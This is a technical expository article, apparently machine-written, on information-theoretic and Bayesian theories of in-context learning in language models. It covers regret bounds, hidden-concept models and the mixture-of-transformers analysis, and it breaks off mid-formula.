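# Information-theoretic accounts of in-context learning, and whether rough theories explain large models

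## In-context learning and the tools needed to analyse it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to get better at a task by using material in its prompt, with no change to the model. For example, if a prompt contains a few sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence, the model will usually translate the new one. Nobody programs this behaviour in, and ordinary training does not obviously require it. Researchers who take the information-theoretic approach compare a real model with an ideal predictor that has the same text and past experience, and measure in bits how far the model falls short. They can do this while knowing very little about how the model works inside.

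### A prompt that carries a task

The ability came to wide notice in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it several tasks that it was unlikely to have met before. In one of them they took common English words, put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, and asked for the original word back. A line of the prompt looks like this:

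s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession

The prompt holds up to a hundred such lines and then a last one that stops at the equals sign. With an instruction and no examples, GPT-3 recovered 8.26% of the words. One example raised that to 45.4%, and the full set of examples to 67.2%. The weights were the same in all three conditions. (Examples were no cure-all. When the task was to read words spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed below half a percent however many it saw.)

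Brown and colleagues thought the model seemed to learn such tasks on the spot, since it could rarely do them without examples and the puzzles seemed too artificial to be common in its training text, though they could not rule this out. In a footnote on the word "learning", they left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern it met in training. Usage has since shifted, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often reserve the term for cases where a model appears to learn something new.

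Some definitions of in-context learning are also broader than others. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, define it as predicting the right answer to a query from a set of demonstrations, which fits the unscrambling prompt exactly. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) counts any use of earlier observations to support later predictions, even recalling a single item after a delay, as long as the system acquired that ability by training on many sequences. The broader definition better suits the mathematics below, which scores the prediction of every token, whether or not the preceding text looks like a list of examples.

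### Next-token prediction with fixed weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The tokens it has received so far are its context, which in GPT-3 could hold up to 2,048. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. The weights don't change after training, so examples in a prompt can affect the prediction only by being part of the input.

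Almost all large language models are transformers, networks in which layers of attention alternate with layers that process each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines attention as a weighted sum of vectors, with the largest weights on those whose "keys" best match the current position's "query". Attention can therefore move information from an example early in the prompt to the position where the model produces its answer.

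Some machines could already learn from examples without changing their weights before 2020. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, GPT-3's ability to do so was puzzling because it had been trained only to predict the next token, whereas earlier systems had been trained specifically to learn this way.

### Measuring a forecast in bits

Log loss is the basic score. If a model gave probability Q(x) to the token x that came next, it pays

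log loss = −log₂ Q(x).

The log loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, 3 bits if it gave it 1/8, and zero if it was certain of it. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Language models train on this same loss, which is a large part of why the theory is relevant to them.

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities p pays something, because the outcome is still random. The average payment is the entropy:

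H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

The entropy H(X) of a random variable X measures how uncertain X is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) relate entropy to code length. The best code for X that a receiver can decode as it arrives needs between H(X) and H(X) + 1 bits on average.

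A forecaster who believes Q when the truth is P pays extra. The average surcharge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the usual sense.

The remaining quantities need a hidden source, written θ. This is the unobserved task, concept or set of parameters that generated a given sequence. In the unscrambling prompt, θ might be the rule "remove the stray symbols". The prior P(θ) is the probability of each possible source before any of the context has come in. The posterior is the same thing afterwards, and Bayes' rule connects them:

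P(θ | context) = P(θ) · P(context | θ) / P(context).

In words, sources that made the context likely gain probability at the expense of those that did not. The Bayes predictor never commits to a single source. It lets every possible source make a forecast and averages the forecasts by posterior probability:

B(next | context) = Σ P(θ | context) · P(next | context, θ),

where the sum runs over all θ (an integral, if θ is continuous). Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, call this predictor "informed Bayes", because it knows the family of possible sources and the prior over them, though not which source produced the sequence in front of it.

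Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(θ; X) = H(θ) − H(θ | X).

H(θ | X) is the average uncertainty about the source that remains after seeing X, so the difference is the average reduction in uncertainty. Swapping θ and X gives the same value.

Regret, finally, is the expected extra log loss of a predictor Q compared with one that knows the source:

regret of Q = average of D( P(next | context, θ) ‖ Q(next | context) ),

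with the average taken over sources and contexts. The Bayes predictor has regret too, since it has to work out θ from limited evidence. For a trained network it is therefore useful to separate the regret that any predictor would suffer from the part that is the network's own fault. Feder and Urbanke call the latter the gap to Bayes: the network's regret minus that of the Bayes predictor.

### One coin, two priors

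Feder and Urbanke's simplest source illustrates all of this. Someone picks a coin and tosses it repeatedly, writing 1 or 0 each time. The coin's bias, its probability of giving a 1, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. This bias is the hidden source. The first three tosses give 1, 1, 0, and the task is to find the probability that the fourth gives a 1.

A coin with bias 0.8 produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. For bias 0.2 the figure is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability of bias 0.8 is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. The forecast averages the two coins:

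0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Now let the bias be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After n₁ ones and n₀ zeros, the Bayes predictor for this uniform prior gives a probability of (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₀ + 2) that the next value is 1. After the sequence 1, 1, 0, this probability is 3/5, or 0.6.

The two forecasts differ only because the priors differ. The tosses and the rule for combining evidence are the same in both cases, so the data alone don't determine either forecast.

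More data does not always remove the difference between the two predictors. Suppose the coin's bias is really 0.6. The uniform-prior predictor converges to 0.6. The two-point predictor can't, because 0.6 is not one of its two options. It assigns more and more probability to 0.8, the nearer option, and its average loss stays about 0.15 bits per toss above the minimum, however many tosses it sees.

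The example also gives mutual information a size. Before any toss, the two-point prior has 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias. After one toss, whichever way it lands, the posterior is 0.8 against 0.2, whose entropy is 0.72 bits. The mutual information between the bias and a single toss is therefore 0.28 bits. (In the sequence 1, 1, 0 the zero cancels one of the ones, which is why three tosses left the posterior where one would have.)

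### Why no other forecast does better on average

Take any context, and let Q be any forecast made from it. If the source came from the prior, then the next token, given only the context, has exactly the distribution B that the Bayes predictor announces. The expected log loss of Q is therefore

Σ B(x) log₂ 1/Q(x) = Σ B(x) log₂ 1/B(x) + Σ B(x) log₂ [B(x)/Q(x)] = H(B) + D(B‖Q).

The entropy H(B) does not depend on Q. The divergence D(B‖Q) is zero only when Q equals B, and it is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, −D(B‖Q) = Σ B(x) log₂ [Q(x)/B(x)] is at most log₂ Σ Q(x), which is at most zero because probabilities add up to no more than 1. So B is the only forecast with the lowest expected log loss. Averaging over contexts extends the result to whole sequences. Feder and Urbanke give a version of this argument, as do Jeon and Van Roy. It needs no assumption about the kind of source.

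The Bayes predictor does best on average when sources are weighted by their probability, but another predictor can do better on a particular source. In the coin example, under the two-point prior and after 1, 1, 0, the Bayes forecast of 0.68 has an expected loss of 0.904 bits, against 0.924 for a forecast of 0.6. If the bias is 0.8, the Bayes forecast also has the smaller regret, 0.05 bits against 0.13. But if the bias is 0.2 and the two early 1s were a fluke, the forecast of 0.6 has the smaller regret, 0.48 bits against 0.70.

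The result identifies the minimum of the training objective but doesn't prove that a trained network reaches it. Feder and Urbanke note that the architecture has to be able to express something close to B, and the optimiser has to find it from a finite number of sequences. Expressing B can be hard. In one of their sources, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair of values, and the exact forecast sums over 259,459,200 ways of assigning the pairs. Jeon and Van Roy accept that computing the ideal forecast may be intractable, but they defend studying it on Claude Shannon's principle of "information first, then computation", which means finding out what the data allow and then seeing how close a practical algorithm comes. They point to a few settings where gradient-based training attains the ideal rates, but whether it does so elsewhere has to be checked case by case.

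The computer scientist Gabriel Poesia, in a remark reported in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, observed that a model can match the Bayes predictor's error rate without behaving like it. In the coin example, both priors put the forecast above one half exactly when ones outnumber zeros, so the two predictors make the same best guess after every sequence and have the same error rate. Log loss can distinguish them because it scores the probabilities themselves.

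### What, why and how

Suppose a transformer trained on such coins answers 0.68 after 1, 1, 0. It is easy to run together three questions about it.

The question of what a model predicts concerns only its inputs and outputs. The Bayes predictor offers a precise answer to test, since it specifies which probabilities to expect in each context.

The optimality result and the data together partly explain why training produced that behaviour. Every training sequence comes from a freshly picked coin, so, as Feder and Urbanke stress, the weights can store only what the sequences have in common, namely that they come from coins and how the coins' biases are distributed. The model has to get the current coin's bias from the context. A full explanation would also cover why the optimiser arrived at this solution rather than a worse one, which the identity above does not help explain.

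How does the network do it? It might count ones and zeros and apply a formula, or it might do something that merely comes to the same thing on the sequences anyone has tried. Forecasts alone cannot settle this. It takes evidence from the network's internals, such as the work on induction heads, attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. (The split resembles the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain.)

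A theory can do well on the first of these and contribute nothing to the last. Such a theory is rough, in the sense that it predicts coarse quantities, such as average loss at a given context length, from few assumptions and without describing the mechanism, meaning the parts of the network and the steps by which they turn an input into an output. Plenty of good science is rough in this way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of neural networks should aim at aggregate statistics and deliberately give up detail, since a map at the full resolution of the world would be useless. They mean a theory of the training process, which the Bayes predictor is not, but their idea that coarseness can be a choice rather than a defect applies to it too.

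The opposite ideal is a compact description of how a trained network works, short enough for a person to grasp and complete enough to reproduce the network's performance. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate the idea with games. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has a comparable list for Go, even though programs play it at a superhuman level. They also point out that people can understand the code that defines and trains an image-recognition network, which may be fewer than 100 lines, but not the millions of weights that training produces. An engineer who had a compact description could write the network directly, without training it.

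The formula (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₀ + 2) may compactly describe the forecasts of a transformer trained on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases. To claim that it also describes how the network computes those forecasts, someone would have to show that the weights implement it.

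## Proofs that prompting can be inference about a hidden source

In the coin example, the test sequences came from the same process as the training sequences, so the Bayes predictor was the right standard. But a prompt made of worked examples strings together unrelated sentences that share a pattern. Few ordinary documents do this, so a model trained on ordinary documents might not be able to use such a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) began this line of theory by proving that these prompts can still work under certain assumptions about the training text. Later proofs have replaced most of those assumptions.

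### Documents with a concept behind them

Xie and colleagues suppose that the training text comes from hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between unseen states. The current state alone fixes the probability of each token and each next state. Each document has a concept, drawn from a prior, which sets the probabilities of moving between states. This concept is the hidden source θ, and it stays the same for the whole document. One concept might be short biographies, in which a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. Recognising from the opening lines that a document is a biography makes the rest easier to predict, so next-token training favours models that infer the concept.

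A prompt consists of n examples of k tokens each, each followed by a delimiter such as a line break, and then a test input. In Xie and colleagues' illustration, the examples are "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the test input is "Marie Curie was". All of them share one concept, θ*, but each example starts independently of the one before it. The prompt therefore contains transitions that almost never occur in training text. After "German", a biography would continue with "physicist", not "Mahatma Gandhi".

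The proof also assumes that the language model has learned the training distribution perfectly. This makes the model exactly the Bayes predictor, so the proof then has to show that its posterior concentrates on θ* despite the unnatural transitions between the prompt's examples.

### Posterior odds and the distinguishability condition

Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, initially equally likely, and each example in the prompt is four times as probable under the right task as under the wrong one. If the examples are independent, the ratios multiply, so three examples give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a posterior probability of 98.5% for the right task. If the prior odds had been 16 to 1 against the right task, three examples would still have brought them to 4 to 1 in favour.

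Each example supplies 2 bits of evidence for the right task, a ratio of 4 to 1, but the join that comes with it can favor the wrong task. If the join is twice as probable under the wrong task, it takes away 1 bit. The net ratio per example is then 2 to 1, and three examples give 8 to 1. If the join is five times as probable under the wrong task, it takes away 2.3 bits. The net ratio is then 4 to 5, so the odds for the right task are about 1 to 2 after three examples, and further examples make them worse.

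Xie and colleagues' theorem is a general version of this sum. They compare each rival concept θ with θ* through the average log-likelihood ratio per example,

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [ P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*) ].

In the Bayes predictor's average, the rival's weight relative to θ* is proportional to exp(n·rₙ(θ)). If rₙ(θ) tends to a negative number, that weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. A sufficient condition for this, which they call distinguishability, is that for every rival θ

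Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side adds up, over the k tokens of an example, the average KL divergence between the token's distribution in the prompt and its distribution under the rival. The right side bounds the damage from starting each example afresh and from the delimiter. When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer converges to the most probable correct answer as n grows, so its error rate becomes the lowest possible. (The theorem covers the top answer only and does not guarantee accurate probabilities. It also needs the fresh starts to resemble what normally follows a delimiter.)

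Longer examples raise the left side because each extra token can help distinguish the concepts. The evidence comes from the words of the input as well as the pairing of inputs with answers.

The condition fails whenever a rival concept is too similar to θ*, which is unavoidable if concepts vary continuously. But a rival that is hard to rule out also makes similar predictions. Xie and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, the excess error in this case falls roughly as 1/k, where k is the length of an example.

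### An experiment on synthetic text

To try the idea on real networks, Xie and colleagues generated a dataset called GINC: 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from a uniform mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. They then tested the networks on prompts with 0 to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. With 64 examples of 10 tokens each, the percentages of correct answers were:

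| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

Either of two changes to the training data eliminated in-context learning. A four-layer transformer trained on a single concept did not improve with extra examples in the prompt. In-context learning also failed to appear when the training text had random transitions, even though the training data included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. So the mixture of concepts mattered, as the theory requires.

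The table also shows a weakness in the assumption of a perfect fit. With the 50-token vocabulary, the LSTM was slightly worse than the 12-layer transformer at predicting held-out documents (a loss of 1.35 against 1.33) but far better on prompts. Prompts are so improbable as training text that a network can handle them badly while barely raising its training loss. A low average loss on documents is therefore weak evidence that a network is close to the Bayes predictor on prompts.

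Rearranging the same four examples also changed the four-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The Bayes forecast for independent examples of one task does not depend on their order, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, treats order effects in real transformers as departures from this ideal. In GINC, though, the Bayes forecast may itself depend somewhat on order, because the hidden state at each delimiter links neighbouring examples.

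### Later proofs

Xie and colleagues' main theorem describes the limit of infinitely many examples, but a real prompt may contain only five. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gave the first guarantees for a finite number of examples. It also assumes that the training text mixes hidden tasks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, replace the hidden Markov model with a more general hidden variable. They describe in-context learning as Bayesian model averaging, another name for what the Bayes predictor does, and they bound its regret. The Bayes predictor's probability for a whole sequence is an average over sources, so it is at least P(θ*) times the probability that the true source gives. Taking logarithms shows that its total extra loss is at most log 1/P(θ*). With 1,024 equally likely tasks, the bound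 is 10 bits for the entire prompt, or an average of at most 0.1 bits per example over 100 examples.

Zhang and colleagues add a term for pretraining error to account for a network that has not learned the training distribution perfectly. But the guarantee in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* requires the training distribution to cover the prompts, and it may not, because of the odd joins between the examples in a prompt.

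Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, go further in dealing with imperfect training. They split a network's squared-error risk into its gap to the Bayes predictor and the uncertainty remaining in the posterior. Apart from a term for what the network cannot express, their bound on the gap shrinks as the number and length of training prompts increase. Uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with the number of examples, much as in the 4-to-1 calculation. But their network averages features of the examples with equal weights, and it trains on prompts in the same format as the test prompts, so the problem Xie and colleagues set out to solve, of getting from documents to prompts, does not arise.

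Chiang and Yogatama (2026), in *Pelican Soup Framework*, return to that problem with assumptions drawn from language itself. (The name comes from a game in which players recover a story by asking yes/no questions.) They assume that no paragraph contradicts itself and that a word can take on a meaning for the length of a document, as "she" does once the reader knows whom it refers to. In a prompt that labels film reviews "foo" or "bar", the hidden source z* is the link between those words and the meanings "I like the movie" and "I dislike the movie". With T examples, and under some conditions on how the examples arise, their bound is

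average log loss on the labels ≤ (1/T) log 1/P(z*).

This is the O(1/T) rate again, but P(z*) now has a linguistic meaning. If the training text seldom uses "positive" for statements such as "This movie is bad", then P(z*) is small and the model needs more examples. The proof has a gap, because consistency rules out the wrong label but doesn't guarantee that the document continues with a label at all. An earlier version, *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2024), closed this gap by restricting the model's output to the permitted labels.

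Chiang and Yogatama tested the framework on an artificial language of logical deductions. A six-layer transformer did about as well on classes defined by unfamiliar pairs of symbols as on familiar ones, and its accuracy improved with more examples. With four examples, it was barely better than guessing on the two-way tasks, at 57.1% for the simplest. When the examples included the intermediate deductions, as the training text did, accuracy rose to 91.7%. Chiang and Yogatama suspect that the closer match in format was responsible. If so, the mismatch between prompts and training text greatly reduces accuracy.

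Chiang and Yogatama also tried GPT-2 Large on real classification tasks with "he" and "she" as the labels. On film-review sentiment, the model got 65.3% right with 16 examples, against 63.0% with ordinary labels and 51.7% with "foo" and "bar". Pronouns often change meaning from document to document, so the result fits the theory, though they acknowledge that it does not establish the cause.

All these proofs treat examples of a task as more or less interchangeable. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, ask which examples help with which query. Their model has no prior. It picks the parameters that make the answers in the prompt most probable, and then answers the query with those. For n examples and a common class of distributions called exponential families, the expected KL divergence from the true answer distribution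 is approximately r/n, with

r = ½ tr( J_query · J_examples⁻¹ ).

J is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the distribution of answers to an input changes when the parameters change. J_examples is its average over the examples. If an input has high Fisher information for some parameter, using it as an example provides a lot of information about that parameter, and answering it as the query requires accurate knowledge of that parameter.

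For example, a query might depend equally on two parameters, so that J_query has 1 and 1 on its diagonal. If the examples have the same matrix, r is 1. If they reveal much about the first parameter and little about the second, with 4 and ¼ on the diagonal, r is ½(¼ + 4) = 2.125, and the prompt needs more than twice as many examples for the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues prove that matching the query is optimal when the determinant of J_examples cannot exceed that of J_query. Without such a limit, it would be best to make every example as informative as possible, whether or not it resembled the query. "Similar" here means informative about the same parameters, so two inputs could be similar without sharing any words.

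### Which assumptions natural text might meet

The most plausible assumption is that a hidden factor shapes each document and stays the same throughout. The Stanford AI Lab's post gives the example of an FAQ page, which keeps alternating between questions and answers.

*Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) points out that a finite collection of hidden Markov models can be combined into one large one. The past of a text then carries information about its future only through the current hidden state, which with S states can hold at most log₂ S bits. *L²M* (2025) reports that in real text the mutual information between neighbouring blocks keeps growing as a power of their length, although this estimate relies on language models as stand-ins for the true distribution. No fixed number of states can match that growth. Letting the concepts vary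 continuously would add only logarithmic growth for a fixed number of smooth parameters.

Adding states makes the model of language more realistic but the theorem harder to apply. The term ε_start is the logarithm of 1/c, where c is a lower bound on the probability of every starting state. With S states, whose probabilities sum to 1, c is at most 1/S, so ε_start is at least log S. With 1,000 states, the start term alone requires about 10 bits of evidence per example against every rival. Distinguishability is sufficient but not necessary, so in-context learning could still succeed without it, though the theorem would no longer explain why.

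Pelican Soup avoids hidden Markov models but relies on a different idealisation, that paragraphs do not contradict themselves. Real paragraphs sometimes do, through error or because they report a disagreement, and Chiang and Yogatama list such noise among the things their theory leaves out.

### Selecting a task or learning one

Xie and colleagues assume that θ* belongs to the family of concepts behind the training text. Their theorem is therefore about selection, in which the prompt shifts probability towards a task the prior already contains. In-context learning failed when they tested the four-layer transformer on five concepts absent from its training data.

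*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model needs only the kinds of inputs and labels from the prompt, and then relies on what it already knows. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the input-label pairs themselves. Experiments with scrambled labels exploit this difference.

The boundary depends on the prior, though. The uniform-prior predictor from the coin example reaches 0.6 even if no training coin had exactly that bias, and this could be called either selecting from a continuum or learning something new. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, get both kinds of behaviour from one Bayes predictor. Their tasks are linear functions that fall into clusters. Examples change the posterior weight of each cluster and move its centre towards the function that fits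 the data. Under mild assumptions, the reweighting has the larger effect when there are few examples, which looks like retrieving a known task, and the movement has the larger effect when there are many.

This may explain why a few examples sometimes make a model worse before more make it better. The first examples may favour the wrong cluster. Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in one version of GINC but gave a competing explanation, that the format of the prompt was distracting.

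A model with a fixed prior could also perform a task it has never seen by combining parts that it has seen. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) attributes in-context learning to recombining operations found in natural language, and Chiang and Yogatama extend their framework by building all meanings from a finite set of basic concepts.

In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA2, a family of language models from Meta, on altered text-classification tasks. They first replaced the labels with arbitrary strings, making tasks that were very unlikely to have occurred in training. The 70-billion-parameter model scored near chance with a few examples and above 80% with more, so it was not limited to whole tasks it had seen in training. They then kept the original labels and transformed the input text instead.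 The model stayed at or below chance however many examples it had, while a simple logistic regression reached about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model composes familiar tasks rather than running a general learning algorithm. In the first experiment, they argue, it does ordinary classification and then relabels the result. The second experiment is weaker evidence, because even the regression learned little, and scrambling the input makes everything the model learned about the words in training useless. A Bayes predictor with a prior built from real text would also struggle with scrambled input.

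Tasks outside the prior remain the hard case. Most proofs draw the test task from the same distribution as the training tasks, as *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) notes before proving a transfer theorem for two different distributions. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu et al. (2025) trained a transformer that behaved like the Bayes predictor on familiar kinds of tasks but not necessarily on shifted ones, so it isn't safe to assume that a network will stay Bayesian when the distribution changes.

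## Proofs that split prediction error into information terms

The bound of log 1/P(θ*) in the last section takes the prior as given. A language model has to learn its prior from the training text, so a full account of its errors has to include those that come from learning the prior. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024) give such an account for an ideal predictor in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*. They treat the training corpus and the prompt that follows it as one long prediction problem and divide the predictor's log loss into amounts of information.

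### One sequence

Take a single sequence of T tokens, X₁ to X_T, from one hidden source θ. The Bayes predictor's expected log loss per token is exactly

average loss = H(X₁…X_T | θ)/T + I(X₁…X_T; θ)/T.

The entropy H(X₁…X_T | θ), which Jeon and colleagues call the irreducible error, is the randomness that remains even for someone who knows the source. The mutual information is the predictor's total regret.

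To derive the formula, look at one token. The regret on it is the average KL divergence between the forecast of someone who knows θ and the Bayes forecast. This equals I(X_{t+1}; θ | X₁…X_t), the average amount by which learning θ would reduce the uncertainty about the next token for someone who has already read the context. The chain rule then lets us add up the tokens. By this rule, the information that two tokens carry about θ is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds for someone who has seen the first:

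I(X₁, X₂; θ) = I(X₁; θ) + I(X₂; θ | X₁).

The regrets over all T tokens therefore sum to I(X₁…X_T; θ). The same rule holds for entropies, so the irreducible losses sum to H(X₁…X_T | θ). Dividing by T gives the formula.

For the coin whose bias is 0.2 or 0.8, the expected regret is 0.278 bits on the first toss, 0.182 on the second and 0.133 on the third. These add up to 0.594 bits, which is how much three tosses reveal about the coin on average. Jeon and Van Roy remark that an optimal algorithm "never makes the same mistake twice". The initial uncertainty about the coin is only 1 bit, so the total regret never exceeds 1 bit, and the average over T tosses is at most 1/T bits.

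The derivation doesn't assume that tokens are independent. Earlier proofs that error falls with sequence length often assumed fast mixing, meaning that distant parts of a sequence are almost unrelated. Jeon and colleagues call such assumptions contrived. Avoiding them is an advantage because documents have long-range connections.

But the formula holds for every source, including ones that nobody could learn. Suppose θ is an endless string of random bits and the sequence lists those bits in order. Each token reveals one new bit of θ but doesn't help predict later tokens, so the average regret stays at 1 bit per token. Average regret falls only if the information the sequence reveals about its source grows more slowly than the sequence's length. Whether this happens for real text is an empirical question.

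### Documents with something in common

Now suppose a corpus has M documents, each T tokens long, and document m has its own source θₘ. Another unknown, ψ, represents everything the documents share. Given ψ, the sources are drawn independently from the same distribution. For human text, ψ might include grammar, common facts and the range of document types, while θₘ might be the type and subject of one document. The predictor predicts each token from all the earlier documents and the preceding tokens in the current one.

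The same chain rule gives the main result:

average loss = H(corpus | θ₁…θ_M)/(MT) + I(corpus; ψ)/(MT) + I(docₘ; θₘ | ψ)/T.

The entropy is again the irreducible error. The information about ψ is the error added by having to learn what the documents share. Every token in the corpus can help with that, so the formula divides this error by MT, the total number of tokens. The information about θₘ is the error added by having to work out one document's source when the predictor already knows ψ. Other documents can't help with that, so this error is divided only by T, the number of tokens in that document.

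Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so when the unknowns are discrete, it is easy to bound both the error from learning ψ and the error from identifying each document's source. Suppose it takes a million bits to specify ψ and 20 more to specify a document's source. With 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the first error is at most 0.01 bits per token and the second at most 0.02. With a single document, the bound for ψ would be 1,000 bits per token, which is too large to be useful.

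Jeon and colleagues also work through an example in which each task is a list of d numbers that control the probabilities of d outcomes. All the lists lie in the same r-dimensional space, where r is much smaller than d. If d is 1,000 and r is 5, describing the shared space takes about 5,000 numbers, and describing a task within it takes 5. The error from learning the shared space is then roughly proportional to 5,000/(MT), and the error from learning the task is roughly proportional to 5/T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

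The three-term split comes from the first preprint, of January 2024. The abstract of the version that Jeon and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML has only two terms, the error from learning the shared structure and the error within a task. The difference is a change of baseline. Jeon and Van Roy's monograph makes the same change explicitly, subtracting the irreducible error so that a predictor with nothing left to learn has zero error. The ICML abstract also specifies that the decomposition applies to "a Bayes optimal predictor", a condition missing from the preprint's abstract.

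### The prompt as one more document

In this framework a prompt is document number M + 1, with τ tokens, where τ is at most T. The Bayes predictor has read the whole corpus and now predicts the prompt one token at a time. Theorem 4.7 of the preprint gives the bound for in-context learning:

average loss on the prompt ≤ H(prompt | θ)/τ + I(corpus; ψ)/(Mτ) + I(prompt; θ | ψ)/τ.

Here θ is the prompt's own source. The irreducible error and the error from having to identify θ have the same form as before. The error from having to learn ψ needs more explanation, because the predictor may still be learning about the shared structure while it processes the prompt.

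Once ψ is fixed, the documents are interchangeable, so each new one adds, on average, no more information about ψ than the one before it. The prompt is no longer than a training document, so it can add at most the average information per document from the M training documents, I(corpus; ψ)/M. Dividing this by the prompt's τ tokens gives the term in the bound.

This is why a large M leaves only the cost of identifying the source. In the example above, ψ takes a million bits and there are 100,000 documents, so the average document contributes at most 10 bits. Over a prompt of 50 tokens, that is 0.2 bits per token, compared with up to 0.4 for identifying the source. With 10 million documents, the 0.2 falls to 0.002 and the 0.4 does not change. (If ψ has infinite entropy, the information about it must still grow more slowly than the number of documents.)

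Jeon and colleagues say this helps explain how a few examples can be enough, and they fault Xie and colleagues' account for not explaining how such short prompts could work. If ψ contains nearly everything worth knowing about language, little is left to learn from a prompt. The theorem identifies the quantity that would have to be small, I(prompt; θ | ψ), but doesn't establish that it is small for language.

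### Sources too detailed to learn exactly

If a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, the bias has infinite entropy, because writing it out in full takes infinitely many digits. The ceiling H(θ)/T is then infinite and therefore useless. But two or three digits are enough to predict the first hundred tosses well, and each further digit matters only once there are enough tosses to estimate it.

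Rate-distortion theory makes this precise by replacing the source with a short note about it. The rate is how much information the note contains about θ. The distortion is the regret per token of an ideal predictor that has the note and the context but not θ. A longer note allows better predictions, so there is a trade-off between rate and distortion. The least information a note can contain while keeping distortion at or below ε is rate(ε).

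For every ε, Jeon and colleagues prove that

min{rate(ε)/T, ε} ≤ average regret ≤ rate(ε)/T + ε.

The upper bound limits the predictor's total regret to the information in the note, plus ε per token for the details that the note omits. The predictor doesn't have to write a note, and the bound holds for whichever note gives the smallest total. If some ε makes rate(ε)/T equal to ε, the regret per token must lie between ε and 2ε, so the two bounds are within a factor of two of each other.

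They apply this to logistic regression, a standard method that predicts yes/no labels from a weighted sum of d inputs. The source is the list of weights, and the note is the same list with some random noise added. The noise can be larger when there is less data, and a suitable choice gives

average regret ≤ (d/2T) · (1 + ln(1 + T/4d)) nats.

With 10 weights and 1,000 examples, the note contains 16.3 nats, or 0.016 per example. Its distortion is at most 0.005, so the bound is 0.021 nats per example.

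The same method works when the source is a transformer with random weights that generates the sequence one token at a time. The bound on regret grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers, and falls almost as fast as 1/T. One example is a tiny transformer with 10 layers, a vocabulary of 100 tokens, an attention dimension of 100 and a context of 1,000 tokens. With the constants in Jeon and Van Roy's monograph, the bound takes about 5 million tokens to drop below 4.6 nats per token, which uniform guessing already guarantees. On these figures, the bound does not guarantee that any learner could learn even this small transformer from a prompt.

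### A mixture of transformers

Jeon and colleagues combine the two ideas to model in-context learning. One of N transformers generates each document, and the shared structure is the set of transformers together with the probability of each. The predictor that learns from these documents is still the ideal Bayes predictor, not a transformer.

Some of the transformers are much more popular than others. The probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over lists of probabilities, with a parameter R that is far smaller than N. As a result, M documents involve on average at most

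k = R ln(1 + M/R)

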